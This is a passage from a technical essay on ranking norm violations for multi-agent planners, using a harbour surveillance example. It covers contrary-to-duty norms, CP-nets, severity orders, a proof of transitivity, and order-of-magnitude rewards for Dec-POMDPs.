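Adding an exception can easily create a logical conflict. Suppose the designer adds the norm O6 = O(r_u | d), which requires the UAV to reveal its position if a vessel is in distress, but leaves O5 unchanged. Whenever d is true, the UAV violates O5 by revealing its position and O6 by hiding it. The compliance test still works and the program still computes a ranking, so the designer gets no warning. Every world with a vessel in distress now counts as a violation whatever the team does, as in the asparagus problem. If the team can influence whether vessels get into distress, the norms now favor preventing it, which may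 look useful but is not a duty the designer wrote. She can fix this by writing the exception into O5, as O(¬r_u | ¬d).

To find such cases, the designer can list, for each norm, the worlds where its condition holds and identify the norms that all of those worlds violate. The norm passes if at least one of those worlds violates no other norms. O4 passes because every world where nobody intercepts violates O3, and w3 violates only O3. O6 fails because the worlds with d have no violated norm in common, yet each violates O5 or O6. The designer should repeat the check for combinations of conditions, because two norms may clash only when both of their conditions hold.

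The check should be run twice. The first run covers all 128 assignments, ignoring causal links, and finds conflicts between the norms themselves. The second covers only the possible worlds and also finds cases where the facts force a choice between norms. The five harbour norms pass both runs if the patrol boat is on duty. Without it, O2 fails the second run because, if the UAV isn't monitoring and the helicopter takes over, only the UAV is left to intercept, and intercepting reveals its position. This is a functional conflict, so the designer should keep the norms as they are and use the severity order to resolve it.

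### Could a preference network do the same job?

Planning researchers have a compact notation for preferences called the ceteris paribus network, or CP-net. A CP-net states which value of each variable is better, possibly depending on the values of other variables. Each statement compares worlds that differ only in that variable. Gasparini and colleagues use M1 to M3 to argue that CP-nets cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations.

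| Who monitors | Violation set |
|---|---|
| UAV only | Empty |
| Both | {M2} |
| Helicopter only | {M1} |
| Neither | {M1, M3} |

In the intended order, "both" and "helicopter only" are incomparable and lie between "UAV only" and "neither". The violation sets don't quite give this order, because {M1, M3} does not contain M2, so "both" and "neither" are also incomparable. The designer has to specify that violating M3 is worse than violating M2.

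The corresponding CP-net has three statements: it is better for the UAV to monitor, better for the helicopter not to monitor if the UAV does, and better for the helicopter to monitor if the UAV doesn't. Together they produce a complete order, from best to worst: UAV only, both, helicopter only, neither. The CP-net adds the preference for "both" over "helicopter only", which none of the norms requires.

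No other CP-net over these two variables avoids the problem. "UAV only" and "helicopter only" differ in both variables, so a CP-net can rank one above the other only through an intermediate world. If that world is "both", the unwanted preference returns. If it is "neither", monitoring by nobody ranks above monitoring by the helicopter, which contradicts M3. Gasparini and colleagues also consider an extension that makes some variables more important than others, but it doesn't apply here because it requires that the preference over one variable not depend on the other.

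*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) comes to the opposite conclusion. Its example is a town where dogs are forbidden, a house with a dog should have a fence, and a house without a dog should not. These norms are the same as M1 to M3 if "there is a dog" is read as "the UAV is not monitoring" and "there is a fence" as "the helicopter is monitoring". The paper proves that the order a CP-net produces satisfies every norm used to build the net, and that a CP-net for contrary-to-duty norms is consistent. The order for the town includes the disputed comparison, so a house with a fence and no dog ranks above a house with a fence and a dog.

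Both results are correct, because they answer different questions. The 2020 paper shows that some CP-net makes all the norms true, with each norm understood as a preference when all else is equal, while Gasparini and colleagues show that no CP-net reproduces one particular partial order. But their general conclusion is too strong. The paper on CP-nets uses a version that allows indifference, and that version can represent the order for O1 and O2 alone. If it doesn't matter what the helicopter does while the UAV monitors, the order is "UAV only" and "both" together at the top, then "helicopter only", then "neither", as the violation sets require. The counterexample depends on M2, which makes it a violation for both to monitor.

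CP-nets have a more practical limitation for the harbour as a whole. The 2020 paper restricts an obligation's content to a single variable or its negation, and its conditions to conjunctions of these. *A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2020) likewise claims a match with CP-nets only for obligations and permissions stated on single variables. O4 fits the restriction because "nobody intercepts" is a conjunction of three negations, but O3 doesn't because its content is a disjunction.

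The designer could add a variable for "somebody intercepts", but it would depend on the three existing ones, so no two possible worlds would differ in it alone. A CP-net needs pairs of worlds that differ only in that variable to make its comparisons. The test "not q, or p" suits the harbour better because it works for any formulas and any set of causal links.

### Duties addressed to a group

O3 requires at least one agent to intercept but doesn't specify which. The planner chooses by searching for a joint policy, which gives each agent its own instructions. For example, the patrol boat might go after the nearest intruder and the helicopter after the next. The designer can therefore leave the duty collective, and often should, since the best choice depends on where everyone is and what they have seen.

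Splitting O3 into three separate duties, O(i_u | ⊤), O(i_h | ⊤) and O(i_b | ⊤), would change its meaning. All three agents would then have to intercept the same boat, the UAV would reveal its position, and the helicopter could not monitor. If the designer wants to fix an order of responsibility, a chain of contrary-to-duty norms does it better:

- the patrol boat intercepts: O(i_b | ⊤)
- if it does not, the helicopter does: O(i_h | ¬i_b)
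- if neither does, the UAV does: O(i_u | ¬i_b ∧ ¬i_h)

The last norm is violated in exactly the worlds that violate O3, so it should take O3's severity. However, the team now commits a violation whenever the helicopter intercepts, even if the patrol boat was at the far end of the harbour. The designer should either give the earlier norms in the chain a low severity or leave O3 as it was.

O4 also makes it hard to tell who has to act. Its condition is that nobody is intercepting, and this can be true without any agent that could report knowing it. A helicopter that has seen a boat but not the UAV's response doesn't know whether O4 applies. The computed policy has to weigh the probabilities, and it may have the helicopter send a report that turns out to be unnecessary.

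None of this determines who is at fault when nobody intercepts the boat. Three runs could end in the same world even if the helicopter disobeyed its policy in the first, followed a policy that wrongly relied on the UAV in the second, and never saw the boat in the third. The violation set is the same in all three, so the planner ranks the outcomes equally. To assign fault, an investigator would need to know what each agent could have done, what it had observed and what its policy told it to do, and a possible world contains none of this information.

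Even the chain of individual duties doesn't help much in assigning responsibility, because a world without any interception violates all three norms, including the duty of a patrol boat that was out of service. This hardly matters for planning, since the agents share one reward and the aim is to prevent the outcome. An operator who also wants to hold someone responsible afterwards must keep the histories and each agent's observations and policy.

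## Ranking possible worlds by the severity of their violations

Set inclusion can't rank violation sets such as {O3} and {O1, O5}, because neither contains the other. The designer therefore adds a severity order, which specifies, for some pairs of norms, which one is worse to violate. This is a strict partial order, so no norm is more severe than itself, and the designer may leave some pairs uncompared.

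For the harbour, Gasparini and colleagues rank failing to intercept or report an intruder (O3 and O4) as the worst violations, followed by leaving the area unwatched (O2). The mildest are having the helicopter watch instead of the UAV and revealing the UAV's position (O1 and O5). The order is transitive, so O3 and O4 also outrank O1 and O5, but it doesn't rank O3 against O4 or O1 against O5.

Under a severity order, no number of less severe violations can equal a more severe one, so a violation of O3 outweighs violations of O1, O2 and O5 together. If the designer gave each violation a penalty instead, the penalties would add up. In an example from Gasparini and colleagues, a robbery typically carries six months in prison and a murder 25 years, so fifty robberies would be as bad as one murder. A single world can violate each norm only once, so repeated violations matter only when the planner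 compares whole histories.

### When one world beats another

Take two worlds, x and y. A preference for x over y is coherent with a norm if x complies with the norm and y violates it. It is incoherent with the norm if y complies and x violates it. If both comply or both violate it, the norm has no bearing on the comparison. In the later paper's rule, x beats y if two conditions hold:

1. The preference for x is coherent with at least one norm.
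2. Every norm with which it is incoherent is less severe than some norm with which it is coherent.

World x ranks above world y only if, for every norm that only x violates, there is a more severe one that only y violates. The first condition prevents two worlds with the same violation set from ranking above each other.

In w16, the UAV intercepts the boat, which violates O1 and O5. In w3, someone only reports the boat, which violates O3. O3 outweighs both O1 and O5, so w16 ranks above w3 despite having more violations. In w15, the helicopter intercepts the boat and nobody monitors, which violates O1 and O2. Both w15 and w16 violate O1, so only O2 and O5 are compared, and w16 ranks higher because O2 outweighs O5. If one world violates only O1 and another violates only O5, neither ranks above the other.

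*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially the same comparison for self-driving cars. Its rules also measure how badly the car breaks them, for example how long it stays above a speed limit or how much kinetic energy a collision transfers to human bodies. The rules can therefore favour braking even when the car can't avoid a collision. If every rule takes only the values 0 and 1, and no two rules have equal priority, the paper's strict preference is the same as the harbour rule.

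### From comparisons to ranks

The program first finds the violation set of each world. With five norms and 72 worlds, this takes 360 checks. To test whether x beats y, it then takes four steps:

1. Collect V₁, the norms that only x violates, and V₂, the norms that only y violates.
2. If V₂ is empty, answer no.
3. Start from all the norms in V₂, follow the severity order downwards and mark every norm on the way.
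4. Answer yes if every norm in V₁ has a mark, and no otherwise.

For w16 against w3, V₁ is {O1, O5} and V₂ is {O3}. The search goes from O3 to O2 and from there to O1 and O5, so the answer is yes. In the opposite direction, it starts from O1 and O5, which have nothing below them, so it never reaches O3 and the answer is no.

Let |OS| be the number of norms and |Po| the number of severity statements. A simple program would run a separate search for each pair of norms, one from V₁ and one from V₂, which takes time of order |OS|² · (|OS| + |Po|). The single search visits each norm and each statement at most once, so it takes time of order |OS| + |Po|.

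The program has to repeat this for every pair of worlds or every pair of violation sets, whichever is fewer. The total is of order

min(|W|², 2^(2|OS|)) · (|OS| + |Po|),

where |W| is the number of worlds. By calculation, the harbour's 72 worlds form 5,112 ordered pairs, but they have only 18 different violation sets, which form 306. With twenty norms, the bound on pairs of sets is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, so a long list of norms is manageable only if few worlds or few violation sets occur. Transitivity saves some work as well. Once the program knows that x beats y, it also knows that every world whose violations are a subset of x's beats y.

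The second algorithm turns the comparisons into ranks. It gives rank 1 to every world that no other world beats, then removes those worlds. It gives rank 2 to the worlds that no remaining world beats, and continues in this way until no worlds are left. A world's rank is therefore one more than the highest rank number among the worlds that beat it. Gasparini and colleagues adapted this algorithm from Kahn's method for sorting the nodes of a network. An efficient version deletes each preference only once, so it takes time proportional to the number of worlds plus the number of preferences.

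### The fifteen ranks of the harbour

Gasparini and colleagues show seven of the worlds in the harbour ranking. The table below gives the complete ranking, calculated from the five norms and the severity order.

| Other violations | Boat intercepted | Boat only reported (O3) | Boat neither intercepted nor reported (O3, O4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Only O1, or only O5 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
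| O1 and O5 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| O1 and O2 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| O1, O2 and O5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The 18 violation sets come from three independent features. Monitoring can violate nothing, O1, or both O1 and O2. The response to the boat can violate nothing, O3, or both O3 and O4. The UAV's position is either hidden or revealed. All 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations are possible, and they fill 15 ranks because {O1} and {O5} tie in each of the three columns.

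The calculation matches all seven published rows. It does not match a sentence in the 2015 paper that puts the first violations of O4 at rank 10. They start at rank 11, because somebody has reported the boat in the worlds at rank 10. Anyone who takes the threshold for a model checker from that sentence would set it one rank too low.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, has a scoring formula that provides a second check on the ranks. It gives each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In the harbour, O1 and O5 each have a weight of 1, O2 has a weight of 4, and O3 and O4 each have a weight of 8. The totals for an intercepted boat are 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6. The corresponding totals are 8 higher in the second column and 16 higher in the third. All fifteen totals are different, and their order matches the ranks.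 This agreement holds only for single worlds, because adding up totals over time would bring back the problem of the fifty robberies.

Without the severity order, worlds are ranked only by set inclusion between their violation sets. The harbour example then has six ranks, and a world's rank is its number of violations plus one. By calculation, the six ranks contain 1, 3, 5, 5, 3 and 1 violation sets. A world in which nobody intercepts or reports the boat, with violations {O3, O4}, shares rank 3 with w16, in which the UAV intercepts it.

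The severity order also settles more comparisons than set inclusion alone. Of the 153 pairs formed by the 18 sets, set inclusion settles 90, while the severity order settles 150, all but the three ties.

### Why the formula changed

The formula in the 2015 paper is stricter than the later rule. For x to beat y, a single norm that only y violates must outweigh every norm that only x violates. The later rule allows a different norm that only y violates to outweigh each of them.

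Suppose a port has four norms, two about safety and two about secrecy:

- A: do not injure a swimmer
- B: do not leak a secret file
- C: do not damage a buoy
- D: do not leak a restricted file

The port ranks A above C and B above D, but doesn't compare safety with secrecy. Now consider three worlds with the violation sets {C, D}, {A, D} and {A, B}. The 2015 formula gives these results by calculation:

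| Comparison | Only the first violates | Only the second violates | Does the first beat the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C, D} and {A, D} | C | A | Yes, A outweighs C |
| {A, D} and {A, B} | D | B | Yes, B outweighs D |
| {C, D} and {A, B} | C, D | A, B | No, neither A nor B outweighs both C and D |

The first world beats the second and the second beats the third, but the first doesn't beat the third, so the formula is not transitive. It also gives the wrong answer, because a damaged buoy and a leaked restricted file are better than an injured swimmer and a leaked secret file. The later rule gives the right answer, since A outweighs C and B outweighs D.

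If all three worlds are possible, both rules rank them 1, 2 and 3, because the middle world links the other two. But if no possible world violates exactly {A, D}, the 2015 formula gives {C, D} and {A, B} the same rank.

The algorithm in the 2015 paper doesn't follow that paper's formula. It first adds a preference for x over y whenever x complies with some norm that y violates. It then checks each norm that only x violates, and deletes the preference if, for any of these norms, there is no more severe norm that only y violates. The more severe norm can be different for each check, so the algorithm produces the later rule's relation, which is transitive, unlike the one the formula defines.

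The difference has no effect in the harbour, where the norms fall into levels. Any norm at the highest level in V₂ outweighs everything the other norms in V₂ outweigh, so one norm is always enough.

### The proof of transitivity

Gasparini and colleagues prove by cases that the later rule is transitive, moving up the severity order until they find the right norm.

Suppose x beats y and y beats z. Take any norm N that x violates and z doesn't. To show that x beats z, we need a norm more severe than N that z violates and x doesn't.

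1. If y violates N, then, because y beats z, there is a more severe norm N′ that z violates and y doesn't. If x complies with N′, the search is over.
2. If x violates N′, then, because x beats y, there is a still more severe norm N″ that y violates and x doesn't. If z violates N″, the search is over.
3. If z complies with N″, then y violates a norm that z doesn't, and step 1 applies again with N″ in place of N.

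If y complies with N, the argument starts at step 2. Each step leads to a more severe norm and the list is finite, so the steps must end, and they can end only at a norm that z violates and x doesn't. The same steps, starting from a norm that y violates and x doesn't, show that the first condition of the rule also holds.

It follows that the preferences contain no cycles. If they did, transitivity would mean that a world was preferred to itself, which would require a norm that the world both violates and complies with. The second algorithm could also get stuck on a cycle, because it could rank each world in the cycle only after another world in the same cycle.

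### Orderings that nobody stated

The preference rule leaves some pairs of worlds uncompared, but every world gets a rank, so any two worlds are either tied or ordered by rank. Gasparini and colleagues write that the method ranks incomparable states equally. This is true of the harbour with its severity order, but not in general.

Take only the norms A, B and D from the port, with B above D and A compared with neither. Assume that a world with no violations and a world with each single violation are possible. The calculation gives:

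- rank 1: no violation
- rank 2: {A} and {D}
- rank 3: {B}

Leaking a secret file ({B}) now ranks as worse than injuring a swimmer ({A}), although nobody compared the two. {B} has rank 3 because {D} lies between it and full compliance, while nothing lies between {A} and full compliance. A norm that the designer forgets to place in the ordering therefore counts as mild, however serious it is.

Bringing back C below A raises {A} to rank 3, level with {B}. If the port then adds a third grade of file below "restricted", {B} moves to rank 5, provided all combinations of leaks are possible. {B} moves because the port has divided its secrecy norms more finely, not because they have become more important.

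The harbour has the same problem when its severity order is removed. By calculation, 37 pairs of violation sets then receive different ranks even though neither set beats the other, compared with none when the order is kept. One of these pairs belongs to worlds w3 and w16, and the ranking puts the world without an interception ahead.

They return if the designer places O3 above O2 but forgets to place O4, perhaps because O4 looks like a mere follow-up to O3. The calculated rank of {O3, O4} then changes from 11 to 7, the same as that of {O1, O3}. Leaving the boat unreported now counts as no worse than having the helicopter monitor instead of the UAV. The contrary-to-duty structure ensures that {O3, O4} is worse than {O3}, but it doesn't determine how much worse.

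The designer can have the program list every pair of worlds that have different ranks even though neither beats the other. For each pair, she either adds a severity statement or accepts the ordering. She should also look at the ties, since the planner will treat tied worlds as equally bad.

She could avoid the problem by comparing all the norms from the start. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a priority structure in which all rules are comparable. If no two norms tie, the most severe norm on which two worlds differ always decides between them, so the ranking has no gaps to fill. But the people responsible must then make comparisons they may have no good basis for.

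### Could contrary-to-duty norms do this alone?

Since a chain of contrary-to-duty norms can reproduce any ranking, it may seem that the severity order adds nothing.

van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, describe the logic behind such chains. They take a sequence of formulas, each true in all the worlds where the previous one is true and in some others. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every formula in the sequence that the other satisfies. A sequence of n formulas sorts the worlds into at most n + 1 levels. For the gentle murderer, the two formulas are "no murder" and "no murder, or a gentle one", and the three levels are no murder, gentle murder and violent murder.

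The harbour's 15 ranks would therefore need 14 norms. A fifteenth, requiring the worst rank when all the others have been violated, would never be violated itself. A chain always produces a complete ranking, but other sets of norms can reproduce a partial order. For each violation set, the designer writes a norm that is broken by exactly the worlds with that set and the worlds ranked below them. One world's new violations are then a proper subset of another's exactly when the original order ranked it above the other. The objection is correct about expressive power.

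But the designer can't write the chain until she knows the ranking. Gasparini and colleagues also say that their own form is more natural. Five norms and four direct severity statements are much easier to check than 14 formulas that each describe a whole set of worlds.

The difference grows when the norms change. Suppose the harbour adds a duty to keep a log, less severe than all the others, which the team can fulfil or violate in any situation. The designer adds one norm and two severity statements, which rank O1 and O5 above the new duty. By calculation, each of the 15 ranks splits in two, so the chain would grow from 14 formulas to 29.

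### Violations that are worse together

The severity order compares single norms, so it can't represent two moderate violations being serious in combination. The port authority might tolerate an exposed UAV or an unwatched area alone, but consider the two together worse than an intruder that the team only reports. The harbour ranking puts {O1, O2, O5} at rank 5 and {O3} at rank 6, and no reordering of the norms that keeps O3 above O1, O2 and O5 will reverse the order of these two sets.

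Gasparini and colleagues propose a severity relation over sets of norms, so that {O2, O3} could be worse than {O1} even if O1 outranks O2 and O3 separately. They leave open how to compute a meaningful preference without cycles from it. The following statements about four norms E, F, G and H show the difficulty:

- violating E and F together is worse than violating G and H together;
- violating G is worse than violating E;
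- violating H is worse than violating F.

Each statement is reasonable if E and F are harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose the program ignores violations that two sets share, as the present rule does. Then {G, F} is worse than {E, F} because G is worse than E, and {G, H} is worse than {G, F} because H is worse than F. But {E, F} is worse than {G, H} by the first statement, so the three sets form a cycle.

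The existing method can handle many such cases if the designer writes a norm for the combination. For the port authority's example, she adds O(m_u ∨ m_h | r_u), which requires someone to monitor if the UAV's position is known. A world violates this norm exactly when it violates both O2 and O5. If she places the new norm above O3, a world with a reported intruder ranks better than one with the dangerous combination. The proof of transitivity still applies because the new norm is ranked like any other. The same approach removes the cycle among E, F, G and H. Writing a norm for every combination isn't practical, since twenty norms already have 190 pairs, so she should add only those that somebody can give a reason for.

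### Getting the order from the people responsible

A programmer can calculate the ranking, but those accountable for the consequences, such as the port authority and the coastguard, should set the order of severity. Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities for self-driving cars. Developers would then resolve the remaining ambiguities.

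Showing people every possible order would be impractical. Five norms have 4,231 strict partial orders, and Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders for their 19 driving rules at more than 10³⁵. They therefore sort the rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger-comfort rules, and rank the groups. If one group outranks another, every rule in the first outranks every rule in the second.

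Grouping leaves fewer questions to answer but can force unwanted comparisons. In the harbour, one might group O3 and O4 as intervention, O1 and O2 as surveillance, and leave O5 alone as concealment. To place O2 above O5, the designer would then have to place surveillance above concealment, which also places O1 above O5. By calculation, this breaks all three ties and gives 18 ranks.

With only five norms, she can ask about pairs directly. Two of the ten pairs never matter, because every world that violates O4 also violates O3, and every world that violates O2 also violates O1. Comparing two worlds therefore never requires weighing O3 against O4 or O1 against O2. If the answers place O2 above O5, and O3 and O4 above O2, then O3 and O4 must also rank above O5 by transitivity, which leaves six questions. It is better to ask about situations than norm names, because people can picture a situation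 and because violations of O2 and O4 never occur alone.

| Norms | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| O2, O5 | Nobody monitors; UAV hidden | Helicopter monitors; UAV exposed |
| O3, O2 | Boat only reported; helicopter monitors | Boat intercepted; nobody monitors |
| O4, O2 | Boat neither intercepted nor reported; helicopter monitors | Boat only reported; nobody monitors |
| O1, O5 | Helicopter monitors; UAV hidden | UAV monitors; UAV exposed |
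| O3, O1 | Boat only reported; UAV monitors | Boat intercepted; helicopter monitors |
| O4, O1 | Boat neither intercepted nor reported; UAV monitors | Boat only reported; helicopter monitors |

Where the table doesn't mention the boat or the UAV's exposure, the boat is intercepted and the UAV is hidden, unless the boat is treated the same way in both situations. The two situations in each row therefore differ only in which of the norms named on the left they violate, and any other violations are common to both.

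If someone declines to choose between two violations, the designer should ask why. They may consider the violations equally bad, not care which happens, or be unable to decide. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes equivalent rules from incomparable ones, but a strict severity order leaves both kinds of pair unranked. The difference matters because if A and B are equally severe, anything below B must also be below A, and the designer should add those statements. If the port had said this about the swimmer and the secret file, the two would have tied.

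She should then show people the strongest comparisons that the ranking implies. Between ranks 5 and 6, for example, an intercepted boat with nobody monitoring and the UAV exposed counts as better than a reported boat with perfect surveillance. Someone who readily places O3 above each of the other norms may still hesitate over this case. If so, adding a norm for that combination of violations is likely to fix the problem.

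The designer can add severity statements gradually. A new statement never reverses a preference that the rule already gives, provided that the order stays free of cycles, but it can reverse the ranks of two worlds. For example, w3 ranked above w16 before the harbour had a severity order, and below w16 afterwards. People should review the ranks after every addition.

A program can also fit the order to people's choices. Chang and colleagues start from a default order and swap groups as long as this improves the match with human judgements of pairs of car trajectories. In their test on a dataset of 92 scenarios, the default order agreed with the human preference in about 81% of comparisons. Individual annotators agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so no order could have matched everyone.

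Fitting a separate order to each scenario raised the agreement to about 86%. Some improvement was expected, because separate orders can always fit the same data at least as well as a single one, but one case gives a better reason to think that context matters. When several pedestrians came close to the car, swerving to keep a distance ranked higher under the default order, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged the violation differently because the pedestrians had caused it.

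In the harbour, the designer can account for context by splitting a norm. If exposure matters much more during a covert operation, she replaces O5 with O(¬r_u | covert) and O(¬r_u | ¬covert) and gives the first a higher severity. She should also check a norm's wording before fitting an order to it. Chang and colleagues found that 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed when they tested whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road.

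Two authorities may disagree about which violation is worse. When van Benthem and colleagues merge two codes, one world is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under both, which leaves disputed preferences open. A ranking used for planning would fill those gaps according to how many milder violations happen to lie below each norm. The port authority and the coastguard should therefore settle any disagreement that changes a rank before the designer passes the ranking to the planner.

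## Turning the ranking into a reward

The planner for a Dec-POMDP maximises an expected sum of rewards, so the designer has to convert the ranks into something that can be added up over the steps of a run. The obvious choice is minus the rank:

R(s, a) = −rank(s).

Gasparini and colleagues try this reward on three histories of three steps each.

| History | Ranks of the three states | Total reward |
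|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 6, 1 | −8 |
| h₂ | 4, 4, 1 | −9 |
| h₃ | 4, 3, 3 | −10 |

The planner would choose h₁, although it is the only history that reaches rank 6. In the harbour, rank 6 means the team has reported a boat but not intercepted it. At ranks 3 and 4, the team intercepts the boat and falls short only on surveillance or secrecy.

Ranks are positions in an order, but adding them treats them as amounts. Squaring the ranks leaves their order unchanged, but the totals become −38, −33 and −34, and the planner now chooses h₂. The designer cannot determine from the ranking whether to use the ranks, their squares or some other increasing sequence.

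Gasparini and colleagues therefore set two requirements. A history that avoids a worse rank should be preferred to one that reaches it. If two histories have the same number of steps at each of the worst ranks down to some point, the one with fewer steps at the next rank should be preferred.

### The argument against adding penalties

These requirements rest on an argument against penalties that add up. It has two premises and a conclusion:

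1. Violations come in levels, and no number of violations at a lower level is as bad as one at a higher level.
2. If every violation has a penalty on a single numerical scale and the penalties add up, enough small penalties will equal any large one.
3. A planner that adds penalties will therefore sometimes commit a grave violation to avoid many slight ones.

The second premise is arithmetic, as in the example of fifty robberies and one murder. But a run may be too short for "enough" violations to occur. With the penalties from that example, 20 robberies add up to 10 years in prison, less than the 25 years for one murder. A planner with a horizon of 20 steps and at most one robbery per step could therefore add these penalties without the robberies outweighing a murder. The conclusion depends on how far apart the penalties are and how long the run is.

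The first premise makes the main moral claim, and Gasparini and colleagues support it with two practices. One is the legal principle of fair labelling. Ashworth, whom they quote, describes it as dividing offences into categories whose names reflect the kind and seriousness of each wrong. The distinction between misdemeanours and felonies is an example. Fair labelling supports having separate categories, but it doesn't settle how many misdemeanours would equal a felony.

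The other practice is security classification. Gasparini and colleagues take it to mean that revealing one secret document is always worse than revealing any number of restricted ones. They need this premise, but it is open to doubt, because a thousand restricted documents may together let a reader work out what a secret one contains.

Gasparini and colleagues add a practical reason. Authorities impose penalties after the event and take the circumstances into account. In their example, an undercover policeman has to either take part in robberies or commit a murder to gain trust, and the authorities might excuse the robberies. When the team is planning, it knows only that some violations are worse than others. This is a good reason not to copy penalties from a penal code. It is a weaker reason for ranking strictly by level, because a strict ranking treats a murder as worse than any number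 of robberies, and the team may simply not know how many robberies would be as bad.

Philosophers also haven't settled whether many small harms can outweigh a large one. Muñoz (2024), in *Each counts for one*, describes the fifty-year debate on the ethics of aggregation as a stalemate.

Gasparini and colleagues cite Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) for the error of letting small violations add up to a grave one, but Kagan was writing about something else. As *The Significance of Value Additivity* explains, he was concerned with "contrast arguments", which compare two cases alike except in one respect, such as a killing and an otherwise identical letting-die, and infer how much that respect matters in general. The inference works only if each factor contributes the same amount whatever else is true of the case. Kagan's argument is therefore about how the features of a single act combine,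 and it doesn't show that fifty robberies can't be as severe as a murder.

His criticism applies more directly to the ranking itself. The preference rule ignores violations that two worlds share, so adding the same violation to both never changes which is better. The port authority that tolerated an exposed UAV or an unwatched area, but not both, was objecting to this assumption.

### Order-of-magnitude values

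To meet their two requirements, Gasparini and colleagues use a kind of number from Bonet and Pearl (2013, the date of an online copy; the conference paper appeared in 2002). *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* describes how to plan with only rough information about probabilities and utilities. It expresses both as orders of magnitude, in powers of a small unknown quantity ε. For example, ε⁻¹ can stand for a large utility of unknown size and ε⁵ for a very small one.

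A value is a series ψ = c₀ + c₁ε + c₂ε² + …, whose coefficients are ordinary real numbers. The planner needs three operations:

- To add two values, it adds their coefficients power by power.
- To multiply a value by a real number, such as a probability, it multiplies every coefficient.
- To compare two values, it subtracts one from the other and looks at the sign of the first non-zero coefficient.

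However large c₁ is, it can't make up for a difference in c₀. Comparing two values therefore amounts to comparing their coefficients lexicographically.

If K is the number of the worst rank, the reward of the N-Dec-POMDP is

R(s, a) = −ε^(K − rank(s)).

A state at the worst rank has a penalty of ε⁰ = 1, a state one rank better has a penalty of ε, and so on. The total penalty for a history then contains the number of steps spent at each rank. With K = 6, the totals for the three histories are as follows.

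| History | Ranks | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 6, 1 | −1 − 2ε⁵ |
| h₂ | 4, 4, 1 | −2ε² − ε⁵ |
| h₃ | 4, 3, 3 | −ε² − 2ε³ |

Only h₁ has a non-zero coefficient at ε⁰, so it is the worst. Subtracting h₃ from h₂ gives −ε² + 2ε³ − ε⁵, which is negative, so h₂ is worse than h₃. From best to worst, the order is now h₃, h₂, h₁, the reverse of the order given by minus the rank.

A fully compliant state, at rank 1, still has a small penalty of ε^(K − 1). This does no harm if every run has the same length, because two histories that spend equal time at all the other ranks also spend equal time at rank 1. If runs could end early, the planner could reduce its total penalty by ending them.

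For a policy, the coefficients are the expected numbers of steps spent at each rank. Maximising the expected reward therefore doesn't always minimise the probability of reaching the worse ranks, although Gasparini and colleagues write that it does. Suppose one policy reaches the worst rank in 10% of runs and stays there for one step, while another reaches it in 5% of runs and stays for four steps. The expected numbers of steps there are 0.1 and 0.2, so the planner picks the first policy, even though it is more likely to reach the worst rank. Whether repeated steps in violation should count this way is a question about recovery.

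Marinescu and Wilson (2012), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, extend the idea to influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities. They use sets of utility values, so some outcomes can remain uncompared. Ranks order even violations that the designer never compared. A planner using these sets would not have to order them, but it might end up with several policies and no basis for choosing among them.

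### A real-number substitute

Because ordinary planning software works with real numbers, Gasparini and colleagues also consider replacing ε with 1/ρ, where ρ (rho) is a real number greater than 1. A state of rank r then has a penalty of ρ^(r − K), so each rank's penalty is ρ times that of the rank before. Bonet and Pearl showed that, for any two values with positive coefficients, a large enough ρ puts them in the same order as the series does.

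How large ρ has to be depends on the histories. After multiplication by ρ⁵, the costs of the three histories are:

- h₁: ρ⁵ + 2
- h₂: 2ρ³ + 1
- h₃: ρ³ + 2ρ²

h₁ has a larger penalty than h₂ once ρ exceeds about 1.18. h₂ has a larger penalty than h₃ when ρ³ − 2ρ² + 1 > 0. The left side factors into (ρ − 1)(ρ² − ρ − 1), so for ρ above 1 the condition is ρ > (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. With ρ = 1.5, the penalties for h₁, h₂ and h₃ are about 9.6, 7.8 and 7.9, so h₂ and h₃ are in the wrong order. With ρ = 2, they are 34, 17 and 16, which is the intended order.

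For histories of H steps, any ρ above H is large enough to preserve the ranking. If r is the worst rank at which two histories differ, the worse history has at least one more step at that rank, which adds at least ρ^r to its penalty (leaving out the common factor). Only lower-rank steps in the better history can offset this. There are at most H of them, each with a penalty of at most ρ^(r − 1), so they add at most H · ρ^(r − 1), which is less than ρ^r when ρ is greater than H.

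With 20 steps and 15 ranks, this rule gives the worst state a penalty at least 20¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸, times that of a compliant one. Computers usually store real numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. If a total already includes one step at rank 15, adding a step at rank 2 leaves the stored number unchanged. The planner can avoid this by storing the 15 coefficients separately and comparing them in order.

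Uncertainty causes a deeper problem because the expected numbers of steps under two policies can differ by any amount, however small, while two definite histories differ by whole steps. Suppose one policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a single step at rank 15, and another spends all 20 steps at rank 14. For the real-number cost to agree with the lexicographic order, ρ has to be above roughly 20 million. Gasparini and colleagues cite a proof by Tijs that a large enough ρ always exists for problems of this form, but the proof gives no way to find it, so they treat the real-number cost as an approximation.

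The choice of ρ also determines how much risk the team accepts. With ρ = 20, a 5% chance of a step at one rank carries the same expected penalty as a certain step at the rank below. A one-in-a-million chance of a step at rank 15 carries a larger expected penalty than a certain step at rank 10 and a smaller one than a certain step at rank 11. The port authority would therefore have reason to want a say in choosing ρ, even though the designer might think of it as a numerical setting.

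### Hard cases for the lexicographic objective

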